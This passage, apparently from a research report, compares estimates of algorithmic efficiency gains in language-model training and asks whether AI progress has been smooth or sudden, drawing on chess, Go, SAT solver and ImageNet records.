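A broader contest called AlgoPerf measures how quickly training methods reach a required result on several tasks, using the same hardware. *Accelerating neural network training* reports that its first round drew 18 entries from ten teams. The best entries held up surprisingly well when the organisers changed the tasks, which suggests their gains did not come from tuning to one dataset.

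## What do the same measurements show for language models?

Erdil and Besiroglu's method for image classifiers also works for language models, because a language model's predictions improve in a regular way as training compute increases. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to the nine months Erdil and Besiroglu found for images. Other estimates of the yearly saving range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, mainly because the studies measure different things.

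Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason step by step. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining.

### How a better prediction becomes an amount of compute

Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting date. Suppose a developer uses ten times as many operations as it did three years ago, and its new methods need a third as many operations for the same result. Its effective compute has grown thirtyfold, because training an equally good model with the old methods would take 30 times as many operations as it used three years ago.

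The efficiency is harder to measure than the physical compute. Researchers usually start from the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.3. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

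A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the training run. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted one known as the Chinchilla law:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is, because text is not perfectly predictable.

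If a developer divides its compute between *N* and *D* in the best way, the law simplifies to compute = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (loss − 1.69)^6.5, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Halving the part of the loss above 1.69 therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it by 10 percent takes about twice as much. A new method that cuts it by 10 percent with no extra compute is equivalent to about a doubling of compute.

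### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues modified a law of this form so that *N* and *D* are each treated as growing by a constant percentage every year, even when the actual numbers stay the same. The fitted percentages measure how quickly developers learned to get more out of each parameter and each token. The two rates add because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*. For example, if efficiency doubled every 12 months for parameters and every 24 months for data, the compute needed would halve every eight months, since 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

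Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models that developers had tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 230 had enough published detail to use, and these spanned eight orders of magnitude of compute. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold saving per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. After an update to the data, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a much wider range for the yearly saving, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

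Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimate a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold. Developers also used about a million times as much physical compute by the end of the period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a log scale, algorithms supplied 42 percent of this growth and physical compute 58 percent. But physical compute grew mostly because developers spent more and used more chips at once. If chips doubled in speed every two years, they became only about 23 times faster over the nine years, which is 13 percent of the total growth on the same scale. Algorithms would then have contributed about three times as much as better hardware.

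The 22,000-fold figure depends heavily on the halving time. A halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000-fold over nine years, but 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold. Ho and colleagues also found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, although few early developers had enough compute to train the large, inefficient models that would have revealed one.

They made a second division by splitting the fall in perplexity between pairs of models, averaging over the possible orders of the factors as Erdil and Besiroglu had done. Scaling here means adding parameters and data:

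| Models compared | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Algorithms get a smaller share here than the 42 percent above, partly because this method measures reductions in perplexity, while the earlier one measures multiples of compute. The third row is also misleading about the transformer, because the equation assumes the same improvement every year and so counts the switch from the LSTM as about two ordinary years of progress.

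To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues fitted another version of the equation with a separate term for transformers. They estimated that the transformer lowered the loss by 4.6 percent, as much as using about seven times the compute would, with a range of 3 to 46. Such a small reduction is equivalent to so much compute because the loss in their equation falls very slowly as compute grows. On this estimate, the transformer supplied about a fifth of the algorithmic gains since 2014.

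### Why the gains grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing the individual innovations. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and found how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Innovation | What it does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it | Keeps the numbers in the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
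| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the learning rate for each parameter | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU | Changes the function each layer applies to its inputs | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05 times |

These savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the innovations made since 2017 together, the compute needed rose only 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. They compared this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The size of the overlap is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a 2.7-fold rise.

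Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold at this small scale. Published estimates suggested further savings of up to 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives a total of only about 76-fold.

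The rest could come from innovations that save more as training runs get larger. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text and fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = *A* × compute^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer's loss therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so it a little more than doubles each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. Without the four newer innovations, the transformer's *α* was 0.089, almost the same, so those innovations save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale.

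The benefit of changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data also depends on scale. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Under that recommendation, a developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla researchers recommended increasing both about equally, or tenfold each. According to the Chinchilla law, the older division wastes a growing fraction of the compute as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the change improved efficiency 3.7-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, though they could not tell how many developers had followed the older recommendation.

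They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute behind such a model. In the revised version of their paper, the total gain is 3,360-fold relative to the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352-fold, the better division of compute between parameters and data for 3.7-fold, and the remaining innovations, including mixture of experts, for about 2.6-fold. On a log scale, the transformer supplies 72 percent of the gain, and the new division of compute brings the share to 88 percent.

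This is 88 percent of the reconstructed gains, which exclude improvements in data. The total depends heavily on the fitted exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent, while holding the results fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. The two innovations still accounted for most of the log gain in all of these variations.

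### What a yearly rate means if the gains depend on compute

Ho and colleagues' equation attributes all the improvement to time. If the gains depend on compute, part of that improvement happened only because developers were training larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this growth alone would raise the measured efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the same growth in compute adds nothing to their measured efficiency. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline, as in the earlier example with the n³ and 100n² algorithms.

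The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline and the compute budget. For someone training models with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would give. For the developers of the largest models, algorithms improved much faster than hardware.

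At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their total improvement of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 corresponds to 2.1-fold per year. They compare this total with the 22,000-fold of Ho and colleagues and describe a remaining 6.5-fold gap, but the larger figure covers only the nine years from 2014. The yearly rates, 2.1-fold and roughly threefold, are a fairer comparison. The two studies disagree more about whether the measured efficiency would have risen without larger training runs than about how fast it rose.

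Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) counts these findings as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would not work without limits on compute. By this measure, developers become more efficient simply by training larger models with existing methods.

Dependence on scale probably doesn't explain everything. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, language models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more likely explanation.

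### Better data or better algorithms?

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less data because their algorithms used it better or because the data was better. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments do not measure gains from better data.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He compared Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic (model-generated) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include them. Qwen3's training data prepared it for benchmark tasks, so it can score higher with the same compute even if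 its algorithms are no better.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on these combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Because loss depends on the text, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their losses.

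At the largest budget, the best collection of text gave a 12-fold saving in compute and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold saving. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. Patel and Han thought the gains were mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute overlap a good deal, since multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, while they measured a joint saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

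They gave several reasons why this is below the roughly threefold rate of Ho and colleagues. Their models were too small to benefit from many newer techniques, they did not test better tokenizers, and they used only public data. Better data might also matter less for larger models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a huge, uneven collection than from a small, carefully filtered one. Better recipes also helped developers train models at scales where older recipes would have failed, and comparing small models cannot measure that benefit.

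The results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on a 2019 collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggested that the additional variety did not help on their benchmarks, which consist of multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of programming might have given the opposite result.

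### From predicting text to general ability

Most people care less about the loss than about what a model can do. Benchmarks measure this more directly, but developers' models often reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, which is too short to establish a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

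score = σ(*s* × (capability − difficulty))

where each model has one capability, each benchmark has one difficulty, and *s* is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can then be compared even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

They next assumed that capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate *k* from *b*, they estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family used the same methods but differed in size. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

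The range was 1 to 50, mostly because the model families gave different values of *k*. The Llama 2 models implied a fourfold saving per year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold saving. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that *k* was the same at every scale, which the experiments with LSTMs and transformers give reason to doubt. When they used the models with the best *b*, whether or not those were the most capable, the rate rose to about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

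Benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining, but developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of post-training progress. Among the estimates that Epoch AI's newsletter collects, individual post-training techniques are usually worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. On tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of about a tenfold increase in training compute. They also use far more compute for each answer, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. Anthropic has informally estimated a post-training rate of threefold a year, without explaining the figure.

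### Catching up and moving the frontier

A developer can reach an existing level of ability with less compute through distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took 3 percent as much compute to train. The 3 percent figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

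Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to match the best model but doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a level of ability after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress may be faster because developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the level is achievable.

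Scher measured only catch-up progress. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

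The results for individual levels varied from 2.1-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, because some trend lines were fitted to only a few models. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute to train. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

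In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the results depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought that the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models do some of their computation after training. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one level of the index would fall roughly 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026.

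### What falling prices add

Researchers can use prices to measure progress without knowing how much compute developers used in training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on difficult benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They fitted an equation relating price to benchmark score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

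The price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 12-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. To isolate algorithmic progress, the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition between providers should keep profit margins low. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks. Dividing by the improvement in hardware left about 3.2-fold a year for algorithmic progress, with 90 percent ranges from about 1.5 to 8.

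The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. The researchers used a 30 percent annual fall in cost (a factor of 1.43), but the title of their source describes a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar (a factor of 1.3). With 1.3, the algorithmic rate would be about 3.5-fold. The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier models had beaten, the price for a given score on GPQA Diamond fell only about 1.2-fold a year. This is less than the 1.43-fold hardware improvement, so the adjusted rate was 0.85, which leaves no gain to credit to algorithms.

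This estimate measures the cost of using a finished model, which distillation, better data and more efficient code all lower. It does not measure the compute needed to train a new model. The cost of using the best available model still rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens for reasoning.

### Comparing the estimates

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues, the threefold rate from prices and a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The three look like independent confirmation of one number, but they describe different quantities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems:

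| Source | What falls | Period | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Compute for small pretraining runs, including better data | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining compute relative to an LSTM, excluding better data | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.4) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of using a model, after removing hardware and margins | 2024–2025 | about 3 |
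| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, excluding distilled models | to 2025 | 6 (1–50) |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with an earlier model | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

Pretraining studies that measure the loss estimate algorithmic progress at two- to threefold a year, and studies that use benchmark scores mostly find faster progress. The higher rates plausibly include gains from post-training and from training data aimed at the benchmarks, and MIRI's estimate also includes distillation. The studies also cover different periods, so some of the difference could be a real speed-up since 2023, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

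Epoch AI's newsletter put the rate for all training, including post-training, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Its author also gave a reason to doubt the figure. A tenfold rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. A direct comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower rate. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how much other GPT models gained from additional compute, the newsletter estimated that the improvement was equivalent to a 2- to 5-fold gain in efficiency a year.

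## Was progress smooth or did it come in jumps?

A yearly rate, such as the roughly threefold saving in compute for language models, is an average, so it would be the same if all the progress had come in a single year. Grace concluded in 2013 that algorithms in her six areas had mostly improved in small steps, and that progress was fairly smooth over periods of several years. Progress was much less even in single years and on single problems. In 2008, for example, the best chess program's rating rose by more than it typically did in five years.

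### Measuring a jump in years

Chess ratings, error rates and solving times have different units, so AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Suppose a measure has been rising by *r* units a year, and a new record adds *g* units, *t* years after the previous record. The size of the jump in years is then

*g*/*r* − *t*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years.

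AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it puts progress at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it puts it at least a hundred years ahead. A burst that only catches up with the trend after a long standstill does not count, because the formula subtracts the time that has passed. The researcher must decide when the earlier trend began and whether to treat it as a straight line or as exponential growth. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point a clear departure from it.

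*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in areas as different as ship sizes and explosives, and found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them. But AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in general.

### The chess record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that put chess programs ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend. It used the rating of the program at the top of the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, an average of 56.7 points a year, and then rose 303 points to 3,238 in 2008. That one-year rise equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it put the top program 4.3 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts reports as four.

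The ten-year threshold is high. To reach it, a chess program would have had to gain about 620 points in one year, enough to score 97 percent against the previous leader. Even the gain of 303 points corresponds to a score of 85 percent.

The top rating on the list then stayed flat. The leader at the end of 2012 had 3,221 points, within three points of the level reached by extending the trend from 1984 to 2007. A straight line therefore fits the whole period well, even though nearly all of five years' progress came in a single year. The flat stretch may partly reflect which programs the association tested. Grace described Houdini as the top-rated chess program in 2013, but it never led the Swedish list at the end of a year.

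The finding also applies only to programs running on the association's standard computers. Deep Blue, which used special-purpose chips, beat Kasparov in 1997, about seven years before any program on the list reached his 1997 rating. A record of the strongest chess machine at any price might have jumps in different places.

### What happened in 2008

The rise in 2008 had two causes. The Swedish association began testing programs on much faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points, and a new version of Rybka, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time. Grace noticed that the jump coincided exactly with the new computers, but hardware explains only part of it, because two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped at around that time without changing their hardware. The jump on the Swedish list was larger than theirs by roughly the same 120 points.

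The association's own tests allow a more direct division, because it also ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old type of computer. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reprints the results. ChessBase sold Rybka, but the ratings are the association's:

| Program | Old computer (1.2 GHz Athlon) | New computer (2.4 GHz quad-core) | Gain from the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,925 | not listed | |
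| Deep Rybka 3 | 3,066 | 3,227 | 161 |
| Fritz 11 | 2,919 | 3,085 | 166 |
| Shredder 11 | 2,913 | 3,043 | 130 |
| Junior 10.1 | 2,857 | 2,981 | 124 |

On the old computer, the new Rybka was 141 points stronger than the old one. The new computer added another 161, so software accounted for a little under half of the 302-point gain. The old Rybka has no rating on the new computer. If it had gained between 124 and 166 points there, as the other programs did, the new Rybka's advantage on that computer would have been between 136 and 178 points, close to the 141 on the old one. The software gain therefore probably depended little on the computer. The split is still uncertain, because Deep Rybka 3 played only 190 games on the old computer and its rating there has a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

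CCRL's results fit this division. In June 2008, before Rybka 3 came out, CCRL (2008) put the old version 55 points ahead of its closest rivals on four processors. In August CCRL (2008) reported a "massive 200 elo lead" for Rybka 3, though only on its list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. A year later CCRL (2009) rated Rybka 3 at 3,158 on a single processor and Rybka 2.2n2, an older version, at 2,996. This 162-point gap is close to the 141 points in the Swedish tests.

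Some later accounts mention only one of the two causes of the 2008 jump. srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, attributed it to hardware and named Rybka 2.3.1 as the engine involved, but that version led in 2007, on the old computer. AI Impacts credits both causes but relies on Grace's analysis, so the two sources are not independent.

Software alone would have produced a gain of 141 points, equal to two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of one and a half years, much smaller than the actual one. The association kept the same type of computer at the top of its list from 2001 to 2007, while ordinary computers improved steadily, so part of the jump was several years of hardware progress that reached the list all at once.

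Rating lists also contain jumps that don't reflect progress. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on CEGT lost about 200 points, even though the programs of 2011 were still available. Grace attributed this to a change in CEGT's methods. One of CCRL's organisers told her that the last few jumps on its list most likely came from experiments with how it calculated ratings.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

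Each successive prize in the Ing Cup's challenge matches required a program to win with two fewer handicap stones. The program Goliath won with 17 stones in 1991, and no program won with 15 until 1995. HandTalk then won two games out of three with 15 stones and immediately did the same with 13, according to David Fotland's account on computer-go.info.

By AI Impacts' formula, the size of this apparent four-stone jump in a day was zero, because Go programs were improving by about a stone a year and four years had passed since Goliath's win. The prizes could record progress only in steps of two stones, and only when a program entered and won. HandTalk won with 11 stones in 1997. In 1998 Fotland's own program, Many Faces of Go, lost all three of its games with nine stones, according to the results on computer-go.info.

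Handicaps are also an unreliable measure, because a person can learn a program's weaknesses. According to computer-go.info, Jean-loup Gailly beat HandTalk in 1998 after giving it 20 stones, although he was about ten ranks weaker than the players who had lost to it in 1995 after giving it 13. Taken literally, the two results imply that HandTalk had become about 17 stones weaker. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the competition version, but he had also spent many games learning to exploit it.

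AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs is a stronger candidate for a real jump. It gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77 percent of their games, which corresponds to a further lead of about 210 Elo points, or nearly one more stone if a stone is worth 230 points. AlphaGo was therefore about five stones ahead, or about five years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2016, some commentators put it a few years ahead of the trend, and others at least a decade ahead.

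Later versions followed within two years, including AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 2,041 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. That gap equals almost nine years of progress at 230 points a year. No single version would count as a ten-year jump on this calculation, but comparing only Crazy Stone in 2015 with AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would show one. The figures are rough, because a stone isn't worth 230 points at every level and the ratings of the latest versions come largely from games against other versions of AlphaGo.

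The size of AlphaGo's jump also depends on the baseline. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that deep learning was already improving other Go programs before AlphaGo, which slightly reduces its lead over the trend but does not remove it. AlphaGo's strength also varied widely with the number of chips it used, and the programs behind the earlier trend had much less hardware. According to Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts had listed Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. It is not among the investigation's completed cases.

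### Sudden gains in SAT, integer programming and vision

Marques-Silva's solving times for individual SAT formulas contain the largest jumps in Grace's survey. His first collection has times for 1994, 1996, 1998 and 2001, and the solvers gave up after 3,000 seconds. The table shows the largest single step for each formula:

| Formula | Period of the largest step | Seconds before | Seconds after | Speedup |
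|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim200-2_0-no-1 | 1994–1996 | over 3,000 | 0.01 | over 300,000 times |
| bf1355-638 | 1994–1996 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 16,000 times |
| pret150_25 | 1994–1996 | over 3,000 | 0.21 | over 14,000 times |
| 2dlx__bug005 | 1998–2001 | over 3,000 | 2.9 | over 1,000 times |
| dubois100 | 1994–1996 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | over 250 times |
| ssa2670-136 | 1998–2001 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 times |
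| c6288 | none | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | none |

One formula became more than 300,000 times faster to solve between 1994 and 1996, around the time clause learning arrived. Another showed no measurable speedup until 2001, the year Chaff appeared, when its solving time fell more than a thousandfold. No solver solved the last formula within the time limit. The limit also hides any progress made before a formula was first solved, so part of each jump may have been gradual.

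Integer programming had a similar jump across many problems at once. In Bixby's tests, one version of CPLEX released in the late 1990s was almost ten times faster than the version before it. The jump came from implementing theory that had accumulated over decades, including Gomory's cutting planes, much of which the developers added in that one version. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, or about three and a half years of progress at CPLEX's average pace from 1991 to 2007.

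AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest also surprised people in the field. LeCun wrote in his email to Grace's colleague that the whole computer vision community had been "stunned". By AI Impacts' method, however, the jump was small. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4 percent, and measures the jump in three ways:

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 (AlexNet) | Jump |
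|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3 years |
| Log₂ of 1 ÷ error rate | 1.826 | 1.955 | 2.608 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6 years |

AI Impacts preferred the last two measures because cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. All three results depend on a trend based on only two data points. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, the jump in the raw error rate would have been six years instead of three. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 percent, which would make the jumps about three, five and seven years.

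New methods don't produce a jump in every field that adopts them. In 2017, before large language models, srconstantin called deep learning a discontinuous advance in speech recognition, but found that it generally did no better than the existing trend in natural language processing.

### Why totals look smooth

Suppose a test set has 100 problems, and each becomes a thousand times faster to solve in a single jump, at a random time within a ten-year period. About ten jumps happen each year, and each raises the geometric mean speed by only about 7 percent. The mean therefore doubles every year, which is close to the measured pace of MIP solvers, and its curve looks almost smooth even though no individual problem improves gradually.

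Grace's data from the SAT competitions show some of this pattern. Solving times fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, but the results for individual problems were spread almost evenly between no improvement and a fall to nearly zero. About 6 percent of solving times changed by less than 1 percent, and a few problems took two to ten times longer.

Averaging hides jumps only if they happen at different times. When one change helps most of the problems at once, as the new version of CPLEX did, the average jumps too. An Elo rating is also an average, taken over thousands of games and positions, so a discovery that helps in only one type of position barely changes it. Stockfish's developers add many improvements worth about one Elo point each, so its rating rises smoothly. On CCRL, new versions of Rybka produced large jumps in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader are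 barely visible.

How the times are averaged matters too. If 99 problems take one second each and the last takes 10,000 seconds, a new method that cuts the last one to a second reduces the total time about a hundredfold but improves the log-scale average by less than 10 percent. Grace avoided total time for the SAT competitions because it would have depended almost entirely on the slowest problems.

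### How the metric creates or removes a jump

Some results look like jumps only in certain units. Grace quoted a 2012 paper in which Quoc Le and colleagues claimed a 70 percent improvement over the previous best result on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories. Accuracy had risen to 15.8 percent, which implies a previous best of about 9.3 percent. The error rate fell from about 90.7 to 84.2 percent, a reduction of about 7 percent.

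How steady the chess record looks also depends on the units. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responded to readers of an earlier post, which had argued from the straight line of Elo ratings that exponential growth in speed and algorithms can bring less than exponential gains in performance. Some readers had objected that a steady gain in Elo should count as exponential growth in quality.

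The odds of winning grow exponentially when the rating rises in a straight line, so a chart of winning odds could make 2008 look like a revolution even though the data are the same. The 2007 leader of the Swedish list would have had odds of about 1,800 to 1 against the 1984 leader, and the 2008 leader about 10,400 to 1. A straight line fitted to the odds up to 2007 would rise by 79 a year, and the 2008 jump would equal more than a century of progress at that rate. With an exponential curve, which fits the odds much better, the jump is again 4.3 years.

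AI Impacts ran into the same problem outside computing. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven substantial jumps between 1637 and 1876 when compared with the usual linear or exponential trends, but none when compared with a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply. The Eiffel Tower raised the height of the tallest structure ever built by about 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, which was slow because some medieval cathedrals had been only slightly taller than the pyramids. Counting only structures still standing at the time, the jump was 54 years. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

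### What a smooth record leaves open

The records are good evidence that large jumps in the average performance of mature programs are uncommon, but weaker evidence about how far one developer can get ahead. The 2008 gain was only a four-year jump, but Rybka led the Swedish list from 2006 to 2012. Rivals did catch up, and Houdini had overtaken Rybka on other lists by 2013. Houdini's author credited open-source engines with much of his program's strength, but Grace looked for a burst of progress from their spread and could not find one in the ratings.

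Smooth records also come mostly from periods when the effort behind the programs changed slowly, as Grace assumed. AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend when a large company put far more researchers and chips into Go than the small teams that had been working on it. A sudden rise in spending can produce a jump even if the relationship between effort and results stays the same.

The average is also little help in predicting when a particular task will become possible. There was no progress on the formula 2dlx__bug005 through 1998 and an almost complete solution in 2001, during a period when SAT solvers as a group were improving quickly. The formula c6288 was still unsolved in 2008, and the average could not have been used to predict when it would be solved.

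## Why do algorithms and hardware so often seem to contribute equally?

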